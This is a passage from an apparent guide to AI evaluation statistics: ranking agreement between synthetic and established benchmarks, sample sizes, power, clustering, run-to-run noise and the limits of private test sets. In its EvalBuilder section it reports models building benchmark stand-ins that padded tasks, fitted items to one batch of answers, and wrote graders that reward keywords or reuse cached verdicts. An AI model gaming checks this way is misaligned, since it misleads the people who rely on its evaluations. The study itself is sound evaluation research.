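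## Does a synthetic set rank models as an established benchmark does?

To check whether a synthetic set ranks models correctly, researchers run the same models on it and on a reference benchmark, then measure how closely the two rankings agree.

### Three measures of ranking agreement

Suppose four models get these scores:

| Model | Reference benchmark | Synthetic set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 92% |
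| B | 70% | 84% |
| C | 65% | 88% |
| D | 50% | 75% |

The synthetic set is easier for every model, and it puts C ahead of B.

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs of models that both sets put in the same order. Four models make six pairs, and only B and C change order between the sets, so the accuracy is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

*Kendall's tau* is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If there are no ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so each measure can be calculated from the other.

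*Spearman's correlation* compares each model's rank on the two sets. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. B and C each move by one place, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Squaring the differences makes one large move count for more than several small ones. If the synthetic set put A last and left the others in order, pairwise accuracy would be 0.5 and tau 0, but Spearman's correlation would be −0.2.

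With only four models, high pairwise accuracy is weak evidence that a synthetic set ranks models as the reference does. Four models have 24 possible orders. One matches the reference exactly and three differ from it by a single pair, so a set that scored models at random would have a one-in-six chance of a pairwise accuracy of 0.83 or better.

### Can agents build a stand-in for SWE-bench?

*EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for agent benchmarks by having five models each build a cheap stand-in for SWE-bench Verified and another for Terminal-Bench 2.1. (This is a different team from the Zhu and colleagues behind the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.) A model had up to 16 hours to build each stand-in, which meant writing about 50 new tasks and a grader. Only one run used all 16 hours, and the shortest took about four and a half.

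The stand-in had to rank ten models in the same order as the reference. For seven of them, the "visible" models, the builder received the reference scores and trajectories and could test its draft tasks on them. After each round, a program reported how well the rankings matched, and the builder revised its tasks or its grader. The other three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, stayed hidden until the end. After a builder submitted its set, the team collected fresh answers from all ten models and scored them with the builder's grader.

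The first three numeric columns below give pairwise accuracy. Spread is the standard deviation of the models' scores on the new set divided by the standard deviation of their scores on the reference, so a value near 1 means the two sets separate the models by similar amounts.

| Reference and builder | All pairs | Visible pairs | Pairs with a hidden model | Spearman | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
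| *Terminal-Bench 2.1* | | | | | |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.489 | 0.381 | 0.583 | 0.042 | 0.263 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.622 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.297 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.444 | 0.571 | 0.333 | −0.176 | 0.121 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.467 | 0.524 | 0.417 | −0.055 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.689 | 0.619 | 0.750 | 0.467 | 0.641 |
| *SWE-bench Verified* | | | | | |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.571 | 0.550 | 0.591 | 0.190 | 0.985 |
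| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.405 | 0.700 | 0.136 | −0.193 | 3.906 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.429 | 0.550 | 0.318 | 0.137 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.619 | 0.550 | 0.682 | 0.288 | 0.202 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.500 | 0.682 | 0.588 | 0.265 |

Overall pairwise accuracy ranged from 0.405 to 0.689 and averaged 0.53. Five of the ten sets scored below 0.5. The best set ordered 31 of 45 model pairs correctly, but a random ordering of ten models would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so one such result in ten sets is not surprising.

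The scoring behind these figures is slightly harsh because it counts a tie on the new set as an error whenever the reference benchmark scores the two models differently. Claude's stand-in for SWE-bench Verified gave all three hidden models the same score, so all three pairs counted as errors.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's set for SWE-bench Verified failed worst, ordering 14 of 20 visible pairs correctly but only 3 of the 22 pairs that included a hidden model. Each of those 22 pairs includes at least one of the same three models, so badly misplacing those three is enough to produce this result. The other sets did not consistently get worse on hidden models, and five of the ten did better on them. Low accuracy on the models the builders had been able to study is a more basic problem, since it averaged only 0.56.

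Six of the ten sets also compressed the differences between models by more than half. If the reference scores cover 20 points, a spread of 0.25 reduces that range to about five points, which is two or three tasks in a set of 50. A set with accurate scores could still rank models in the wrong order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's set came closest to the SWE-bench Verified scores, within three points on average, but it ordered most pairs of models incorrectly.

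### How the stand-ins went wrong

The saved drafts explain some of these results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found nine tasks on which the visible models' scores matched the SWE-bench order. The rules required at least 40 tasks, so it added 31 on which all the visible models scored the same. Pairwise accuracy on the visible models reached 0.90 during construction, then fell to 0.55 when the team collected fresh answers from the same models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had probably fitted its test set to one batch of answers, although random variation may also have contributed to the drop.

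Other faults were in the graders. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 wrote a grader that rewarded keywords, signs of code and a suitable length. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested the grader with a function that did nothing, surrounded by the right keywords and some padding, and it received high scores. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 wrote a reasonable task about merging overlapping intervals but no rule for grading it, so all ten models received 0.1. Claude's SWE-bench grader stored some verdicts by task and model name, so it could reuse an old verdict when a model gave a new answer.

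The experiment is a hard test of a cheap kind of synthetic set, because the synthetic stand-ins had models answer prompts, whereas the reference benchmarks had agents work through many steps in an environment. Complete synthetic agent tasks might rank models better, but they would cost more to build and run. The study also reports only one run for each builder and reference benchmark.

Established benchmarks also have faults. As an earlier section described, stricter tests changed the rank of all 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. A synthetic set that reproduced the original ranking would repeat its errors, and one that corrected them would score lower on ranking agreement.

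### Better results with generated questions

Agreement has been higher for simpler tasks. In an early study, *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) had six models write imitations of six existing datasets, then ranked the same models on the imitations and the originals. In one dataset, ATIS, the task is to sort travellers' requests for flight information into 17 categories. When each model's results were averaged over the six imitations, the Spearman correlation with the original ranking was 0.94, which, with six models, means that one pair of neighbours had swapped places.

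The synthetic scores were far from the benchmark scores. On ATIS, the mean squared difference was 0.06, or a typical error of about 24 points. The models still ranked in the same order because their errors were similar enough.

Agreement was less dependable when models had to find and classify names in a text. On texts about politics, the correlation was 0.94, 0.71 or 0.20, depending on which of three scoring rules the team used. The label for a request is either right or wrong, but an answer that finds only half of a politician's name may or may not deserve credit, and models differ in how often they give such answers.

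Majurski and Matuszek's *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) provides some of the strongest evidence that a synthetic set can rank models as an established benchmark does. Their system splits a document into sections, has a model list the topics in each, and generates one question per topic. They applied it to passages from 12 existing datasets and compared the results with human-written questions about the same kind of material. For multiple-choice questions from a mixture of five generators, the Spearman correlation between 13 models' scores on the generated and human-written questions was 0.91. In a separate test, they used open textbooks to imitate six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a public benchmark of academic knowledge, and the correlation was 0.83. They checked 120 of those textbook questions by hand and found 111 fully correct.

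The result depended heavily on the question format and the generator. With open-ended questions, the mixture's correlation fell to 0.61. With multiple choice, correlations for single generators ranged from 0.25 to 0.92, and the more capable generators weren't always better. GPT-4.1 reached 0.80, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.89. GPT-4.1-mini included so much detail in its questions that every model scored close to 100%.

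The best multiple-choice generator, Llama 4 Maverick, had also rewritten the human-written questions to make sense without the passage. That might have made the two sets more alike, although Majurski and Matuszek report almost the same results when other models did the rewriting. The range of models tested probably contributed more to the agreement between the two sets. The 13 models included some with three or four billion parameters as well as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and most reasonable tests would put the smallest models near the bottom. Majurski and Matuszek consider the method unsuitable for now for measuring frontier models.

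### Valid items that change the order

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negation implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. They revised their prompts repeatedly and had the model filter its own output. In larger samples, about 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions were valid. In blind comparisons, researchers often preferred the generated material to the originals because it followed the instructions more closely.

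The team then kept only items that one of its members judged valid and that human annotators could agree on how to answer. Models generally found these easier than the originals. On DROP, all five models scored 16 to 24 points higher. On CondaQA, the gains were uneven:

| Model | Human-written questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% (1st) | 81.4% (3rd) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% (2nd) | 79.7% (4th) |
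| o3-mini | 72.4% (3rd) | 83.1% (2nd) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7% (4th) | 76.3% (5th) |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% (5th) | 84.1% (1st) |

GPT-4o went from last to first, and only four of the ten pairs of models were in the same order in both versions. Under a stricter score, which requires a model to answer the same question correctly for four variants of a passage, Llama went from first to last. The percentages imply only about 44 such groups of questions in each version, so chance may account for some of the reordering.

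Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. Their DROP results are more encouraging, because all ten pairs of models kept their order, but the synthetic CondaQA set put the models in the wrong order. This may be partly because the original scores covered 24 points on DROP and only 11 on CondaQA. An airline would not have discovered the CondaQA error by checking every item for validity.

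### Tuning one system or choosing a model

Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) found in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* that a synthetic set can be good enough for one kind of comparison and unreliable for another. They tested question-answering systems that search a collection of documents and pass the most relevant extracts to a language model. Two of their four collections came from the software company Pega, whose employees had asked such systems real questions. For each collection, the researchers compared 94 to 100 human questions with 100 written by GPT-4o.

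The first experiment kept the language model the same and changed the search. The four versions retrieved one extract, up to five, up to ten, or ten regardless of how well they matched. With BLEU, which measures overlap in wording with a reference answer, Kendall's tau between the human and synthetic rankings averaged 0.84. That is about the average if two collections gave identical rankings and the other two each had one pair reversed. With two other measures of how closely an answer matched the reference, tau averaged 0.67.

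The second experiment kept the search the same and compared up to five language models. Agreement varied widely between collections and scoring methods, and some correlations were negative.

van Elburg and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The synthetic questions were simpler and more specific than the real ones, and every system did better on them. In the first experiment, all the answers came from one model with one style, so the error from artificial items (*b* in the first section) mostly cancelled. In the second, the models' styles differed and it didn't.

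Even in the first experiment, the synthetic and real questions barely agreed on which systems were better at putting relevant extracts first, with tau averaging only 0.08. The synthetic questions rarely needed more than the best-matching extract, whereas real questions often did, so they didn't reveal this difference between systems. The team didn't test any of its correlations for statistical significance because it had so few systems to rank.

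For the airline, this suggests that synthetic conversations are more reliable for choosing between two versions of a search tool than between two models. Changing the tool could still affect how well the agent handles synthetic requests, for example if the new version works well only when the passenger gives a full booking reference.

### Do models do better on items they wrote?

GPT-4o wrote the questions in that study and was also one of the models compared, which could have given it an advantage. A model's high score on items it wrote could also mean that the model is strong or the items are easy, so Maheshwari and colleagues defined a *bias factor* to measure the advantage. Suppose a model scores 10 points above the average of all the models on items it wrote, and 4 points above average on items that other models wrote. Its bias factor is the difference, 6 points or 0.06.

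Mixtral 8x7B had an average bias factor of 0.061, though most of that came from one dataset. The paper concludes that smaller models favour their own data and larger ones don't, but its results are too mixed to support that. GPT-4o had a higher average bias factor than GPT-4o-mini, and both Llama models did slightly worse on items they had generated themselves.

Later studies found a more consistent self-bias. *Silencer* (2025) reports that models generally did better on tests they had generated, with an average self-bias of 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on another. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), which mainly concerned translation, every model ranked itself first, contrary to the order the other models agreed on. The bias came partly from the texts each model wrote for translation and partly from its grading of the translations, and was larger when the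 two were combined. Instructing the models to vary their texts didn't remove the bias, because each model's texts still had a recognisable style. Making the texts more varied, by the team's own measure, did reduce it.

An agent set with a programmed grader avoids the grading half of this problem, but a simulated passenger still talks in its author's style. The simplest precaution is to have a model outside the comparison write the items, preferably one from another developer. Splitting the writing between models can also help. If each model gains 6 points on its own items and A writes the whole set, A's lead over B is 6 points too large. If A and B write half each, both gain 3 points and the advantage cancels, but a third model that wrote nothing would still score 3 points too low relative to them.

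### Predicting agent scores from existing questions

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) uses existing test items, rather than new ones, to predict models' scores on four agent benchmarks. The items come from a pool of almost 60,000 in 19 benchmarks of simpler skills, such as planning, logic and short programming problems. For each agent benchmark, the method picks 100 items on which known models' results track their agent scores, then fits a formula that predicts a new model's score from its answers. In each trial, the team left out one of 14 models, chose the items and fitted the formula using the other 13, then predicted the omitted model's score.

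This worked much better than the stand-ins in *EvalBuilder*. Pairwise accuracy averaged 84% and Spearman's correlation averaged 0.81, at less than 1% of the cost of the full agent benchmarks. Model rankings on SWE-bench Verified were the hardest to match, at 79% and 0.67. The two studies ranked different models, so the gap between their results doesn't measure exactly how much better selection works than generation, but cheap questions can clearly carry information about agent performance.

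Test items can predict a model's benchmark score without resembling the work agents do. SWE-bench Verified is a text-only programming benchmark, yet 65 of the 100 items chosen to predict its scores tested image understanding. Song and colleagues explain that these items separate the strongest models well, while most of the models could already do the simpler programming items. Such a set may help a developer decide which model to test in full, but it can't show what an agent does wrong. Training a model to solve visual puzzles could also raise its predicted score without making it better at fixing software.

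The trials also gave the method an advantage it may not have with a new model. When the team left out Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, the other 13 models still included Claude Opus 4.5. Song and colleagues warn that errors may be larger for a model unlike those used to fit the formula.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured how serious this problem can be. They compared 11 ways of estimating a model's score on a full benchmark from a small part of it. They used 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. In one experiment, the known and new models were random draws from the same group. In the other, the known models were the weaker half and the new ones were the top 30%. These are the average errors, in percentage points, for three of the methods with 50 items:

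| Method | New models similar to known ones | New models stronger than known ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Formula fitted to known models | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Prediction corrected with the new model's own results | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The fitted formula was more accurate than the plain average among similar models, but its error was about three times as large for stronger ones. The corrected method predicts the new model's results on the unused items, then adjusts for its prediction errors on the 50 items the model has answered. It was slightly more accurate than the plain average even for stronger models, though the advantage almost disappeared with 200 items.

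Zhang and colleagues also conclude that no method beats a random sample of twice the size. Their averages don't fully support this, since a random sample of 100 items was off by 3.3 points, while the fitted formula was off by 2.9 with only 50 items. Prediction can therefore save money when the models are alike. The study measured errors in scores. If the estimates for all the new models were off by the same amount, their order would not change, but it would still be a mistake to compare those estimates with the known scores of older models.

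If a builder revises synthetic items until they rank known models as the established benchmark does, the set becomes fitted to those models. It may then rank the next minor release from the same developers correctly but misrank a model with different strengths.

### Close competitors and new models

A synthetic set can correlate highly with an established benchmark across many models and still be unable to separate close competitors. Suppose ten models form five closely matched pairs, and a synthetic set puts the five pairs in the right order but ranks the two models in each pair at random. It will get all 40 comparisons between models from different pairs right, and on average half of the 5 comparisons within pairs, for an expected pairwise accuracy of 42.5/45, or 94%. Yet it would not help an airline choosing between two closely matched models.

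Agreement between the two rankings is more useful when reported separately for large and small gaps on the established benchmark, because an error that leaves a 20-point lead intact can reverse a 3-point lead. Buyers choosing among the leading models often face gaps of about 3 points, where the evidence for synthetic rankings is weakest.

Writing items from the same material as the reference removes one source of error, and it probably contributed to Majurski and Matuszek's good results, but it isn't enough by itself to make the rankings match. The generated CondaQA questions used the same passages as the human ones, and van Elburg and colleagues drew both kinds of question from the same document collections, but the model rankings still differed between generated and human questions.

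If a synthetic set ranked past models as the reference benchmark did, that can justify using it to screen similar models or to tune a system between full tests. For an unfamiliar model, the airline can check whether the set still ranks correctly only by running that model on the reference benchmark too, and then it can compare the models on that benchmark directly.

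## How large a difference between models can a small set detect?

Suppose the airline writes 50 valid items. Model A passes 35 of them (70%) and model B passes 30 (60%). Another 50 items written the same way would produce different scores, so part of the 10-point gap may be luck. The *standard error* measures how much a result typically varies from one such set to another.

### The error in a score and in a gap

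Each item counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the model's true pass rate is *p*, the variance of one result is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*, so the standard error of the pass rate is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 50 items, this is 6.5 points for A and 6.9 for B. If the two scores are independent, the variance of the gap is the sum of their variances, so its standard error is

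√(0.065² + 0.069²) ≈ 0.095, or 9.5 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in either direction, or about 19 points here, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from a 29-point lead for A to a 9-point lead for B. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out these formulas for language model evaluations and recommended reporting the standard error beside every score.

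### How many items a comparison needs

*Power* is the chance that a test detects a real gap of a given size. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and aim for 80% power. An observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting the gap δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

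*n* = 2.8² × [*p*A(1 − *p*A) + *p*B(1 − *p*B)] / δ².

It takes about 350 items to tell a model that scores 70% from one that scores 60%. If the scores are 65% and 60%, it takes about 1,470, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items needed.

If two models' true pass rates are 60% and 70%, the airline would detect the difference with 50 items only about 18% of the time, and the weaker model would score higher about one time in eight. With the weaker model at 60%, the smallest gap the airline could reliably detect with 50 items is about 24 percentage points.

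### Giving both models the same items

These figures are calculated as if each model were tested on its own random set of items. Testing both models on the same items makes the comparison more precise, because an item that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out when their scores are subtracted. Only items on which their results differ help to tell the models apart.

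If the models disagree on a share *d* of the items, the variance of the difference on one item is *d* − δ², which is close to *d* when the gap is small. The required number of items is about 2.8² × *d*/δ². With disagreement on 20% of the items, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 630 items instead of 1,470. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found a similar reduction from pairing, by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons between open-weight models. Pairing requires results for each item, so a buyer who has only two companies' average scores can't use it.

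*McNemar's test* is the standard way to compare paired passes and failures. The airline's results might look like this:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 27 | 8 |
| A fails | 3 | 12 |

The test ignores the 39 items on which the models agree. If they are equally good, each of the other 11 is like a coin toss that either model could win. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3, in either direction, is

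2 × (165 + 55 + 11 + 1) / 2¹¹ ≈ 0.23,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 8, 9, 10 or 11 heads. Equally good models would produce a split like this almost a quarter of the time.

A 10-point gap on 50 items can never reach the 5% level in this test. The best case for A is to pass everything B passes and five items more, but two equally good models that disagree on five items would split 5–0 in one direction or the other 6.25% of the time (2/2⁵). Reaching the 5% level takes at least six disagreements, all in the same direction. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of agents' reliability with 60 tasks per benchmark, therefore couldn't detect any gap below 10 points. It would have detected a change that truly improved 5% of the tasks only 7.9% of the time, and would have needed 157 tasks to detect it reliably. That is a quarter of the 630 above because the two versions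 disagree on only 5% of tasks rather than 20%.

Pairing helps less when the models behave very differently. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents act within their authority, has 45 paired scenarios. If two models' results differ on 10 of them, the smallest gap the set can detect with 80% power is about 18.5 points. That minimum rises to 42.4 points if the results differ on all 45.

### Fifty items from ten templates

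The formulas also require independent items, which generated sets often lack. Suppose the airline's 50 items come from 10 templates, with five items each. An agent that misunderstands the insurance rule will probably fail all five insurance items. If ρ is the correlation between results from the same template and each template has *m* items, the variance of the score grows by the *design effect*,

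1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With ρ = 0.5, this is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 50 items carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. The margin of error on B's 60% grows from 14 to 24 percentage points.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made from templates. The standard deviation of a small maths model's score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so increasing the number of problems per template from five to ten reduces the standard deviation by only 2%.

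Real tasks from a common source can be much less alike. SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from 12 software projects, and the typical correlation between tasks from the same project was under 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

The uncertainty in a comparison of two models depends on how closely the *differences* between their scores cluster. A template that is equally hard for both models doesn't add to it, but a lead that comes from a few topics is less certain than it looks. In Kotawala's example, two neighbours on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard are 6.6 points apart. Detecting that gap would take 432 items if the items were independent, but 13,621 after allowing for clustering by subject, which is more than the 12,032 items in the whole benchmark.

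Resampling whole templates instead of single items partly corrects for clustering. But in Qiu's experiment, which had only ten templates, nominal 95% intervals calculated this way still contained the true score only 85% of the time. The airline would gain more from writing new templates than from refining the analysis.

### More runs or more items?

Scores also vary because an agent may pass an item in one run and fail it in the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single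 file and the other searched a whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug.

The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points on the 500 tasks. On 50 tasks of the same kind it would be about 4.7, because this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Every run uses the same 500 tasks, so these counts apply to finding the better agent on those tasks, not on others like them.

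Miller's formula for the variance of a gap separates the two sources of noise:

(ω² + σA²/*K* + σB²/*K*) / *n*.

*K* is the number of runs per item, σA² and σB² are the average run-to-run variances of the two models, and ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from item to item. Adding runs reduces only the σ terms, while adding items also reduces the ω² term.

Suppose, for example, the chance of passing an item is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. The smallest gaps detectable with 80% power, in points, are then as follows.

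| Items | 1 run | 4 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.6 | 16.2 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| 200 | 12.8 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| 500 | 8.1 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

Ten runs of 50 items and one run of 500 both take 500 attempts per model, but the larger set can detect a much smaller gap. No number of runs would let the 50-item set detect a 10-point gap reliably. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that, when measuring a single agent's score with a fixed number of attempts, it is best to use as many different items as possible. In its example, four runs of 100 items give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs of 10 items.

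New items need writing and checking, so extra runs are often the easier first step. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of items in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing reduced the smallest significant gap between typical models from 11 points to 8, and averaging many runs reduced it further, to between 2 and 4. Run noise is also the only noise that matters when the results don't need to generalise beyond the items tested, as when an airline checks whether an update has broken any of 50 known cases.

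Published error bars often reflect only the variation between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents maintain 32 web applications, reports standard deviations over three runs. It acknowledges that these don't account for the choice of applications, and that grade differences of about 0.01 don't establish a ranking.

Ranking agents can take many runs, even on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of an agent harness with a model 52 times each. When they compared two pairings that used the same model, using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Telling two harnesses apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Even then, the ranking would have applied only to one task and one year of flights. On flights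 from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code.

### Very small sets and perfect scores

The intervals so far rely on a normal approximation. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies it for large samples, but it works badly for small sets and extreme scores. If an agent passes all 20 items, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found such intervals, and others that extended beyond 100%, on a real tool-use benchmark with 20 items. In their simulations with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true pass rate 92.5% of the time, and intervals from smaller sets contained it less often.

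For a single pass rate, they recommend the Wilson interval, among others. With *z* = 1.96 and an observed pass rate *p*, it is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 30 passes out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 46% to 72%, almost the same as the normal interval. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The choice between the two intervals matters most for safety tests, where the goal is zero failures. An agent that issues no forbidden refunds in 50 independent attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 7%.

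Intervals for clustered and paired comparisons are harder to correct. The usual corrections also gave intervals that were too narrow on small sets, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which start from an assumed spread of plausible pass rates and update it with the results. The main simulations gave these methods an advantage because the simulated pass rates came from the same spread the methods assumed. When the team varied that assumption, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the normal ones.

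A Bayesian analysis can also estimate how likely A is to be the better model. With 35 passes out of 50 for A and 30 for B, A is about 85% likely to be better, assuming that every pass rate is equally plausible beforehand and the two scores are independent. That may be enough for an airline choosing between two models at the same price, but it is weak support for a published ranking, which would have about a 15% chance of being wrong.

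Very small agent benchmarks have to meet the usual standards once models pass some of the tasks and fail others, because luck affects which ones they pass. Some people accept such small benchmarks because a model can't guess its way through a long, hard task. Wang agrees that one success would be convincing if the task were a famous open problem.

### Comparing ten models or ten prompts

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about two pairs would appear to differ. The *Bonferroni correction* deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold here to about 0.1%. It also increases the required number of items by a factor of 2.14, so detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,350 items instead of 630.

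Among Kotawala's 40 comparisons, 11 had too few items to detect a gap of the size shown with 80% power, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less. After correction for multiple comparisons, the number rose to 14. An airline loses less power to this correction if it decides in advance which comparisons matter. If it only wants to know whether any of nine alternatives beats its current model, it corrects for nine tests instead of 45.

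Choosing the best of several attempts causes a similar error that is harder to spot. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts with model A on the 50 items and reports the highest score. If each prompt has a true pass rate of 60%, and any two give different results on 20% of the items, the highest score will be about 67% on average. If model B is equally good but is tested with only one prompt, A will appear to lead by about seven points on average.

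For much the same reason, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against selecting the best run after seeing the results. The highest score can also be the least trustworthy. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, ten of 312 runs broke the task's data rules, and those ten included the seven highest scores. The remedy is to give each model the same number of tries, choose the prompt using one group of items, and report the score on another.

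### The population behind the interval

All of these calculations treat the items as random draws from a larger population, which Miller calls an unseen "super-population" of questions. A random sample of last year's customer conversations is drawn from all of that year's conversations, but a generated set is drawn from whatever the same generator would write from the same instructions, and customers may never ask most of those questions.

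Generating more items can therefore make a misleading result look more certain. Suppose A and B are equally good with real passengers, but A does 4 points better with generated ones. With 50 items, the margin of error would be about 19 points either way, so the interval would usually include zero and the airline would rightly remain unsure. With 5,000 independent items, the margin would shrink to about 2 points, and the airline would probably conclude that A is better. A larger set measures the gap on generated items more precisely, but it can't show how much of that gap comes from the items being artificial. Adding items also doesn't correct grading errors that favour one model.

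The items in an illustrative set are not drawn at random, so there is no identifiable population of other items that an interval could cover. Repeated runs can still show how consistently each model handles the items in the set.

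## Why can a private set not settle which model is better?

Suppose a software company announces that model A beats model B by 12 points on the company's private set of 5,000 customer-service tasks. With that many independent tasks, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the company may well be right. But because the set is private, an airline that reads the announcement can't tell whether the tasks resemble its own, whether the labels are correct, or whether both models had the same tools. Model B's developer can't tell either, so if the result is wrong, the developer can't show why.

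A definitive comparison is one that people should accept even if they have no particular reason to trust the tester. It has five requirements:

1. The tester states the target, such as changing bookings within the airline's rules. A model can be better at this and worse at spotting fraud.
2. The items are a fair sample of that target.
3. The grader is accurate, and its mistakes don't favour either model.
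4. Both models run under a shared protocol, which fixes the harness, the time limit and the number of runs.
5. Outsiders can check the first four points and expose mistakes.

The owner of a private set can meet the first four by describing the target, sampling real conversations at random, comparing the grader with human experts and publishing the harness. Owners often skip these steps, though they could take them and still keep the items secret. But outside correction is impossible while the items stay hidden, because outsiders can't find a wrong label in an item they can't read. The owner can describe how it chose and graded the items, but readers can't check that description.

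Owners can miss faults in a test set even when they check it carefully. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, checks by language models and deliberate attempts to cheat before its release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that within months, its public issue trackers held more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. Of the 28 tasks that the maintainers then repaired, the Chinese AI company Z.ai had already flagged 11, and other public reports covered five more. Twelve of the 28 had broken because an outside resource, such as a software package or website, changed after release. A private set that relies on such resources would need the same continual repair, but only its owner's staff could notice the faults.

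The repairs raised some scores by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places, and the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings of the 19 agents was 0.958. Undetected faults therefore threaten comparisons between closely ranked models more than comparisons between models ranked far apart.

Outside correction also requires a way to report faults. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes an audit of the tools in four benchmarks. The auditors sent their findings to three of the teams through public issue trackers. The fourth, MM-ToolSandbox, accepts no outside reports, but the auditors could still read its code and publish what they found.

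### The harness and the time limit

A shared protocol is especially important for agents because their scores depend on the harness as well as the model. PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of a November 2026 guide from the AI platform Hugging Face, cites a drop of up to 29.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when only the harness changed. The figure comes from an earlier abstract of the Terminal-Bench audit by Buchanan, Linderman and Re. They switched an OpenAI model from Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to Terminus-2, which the makers of Terminal-Bench provide for models from any company.

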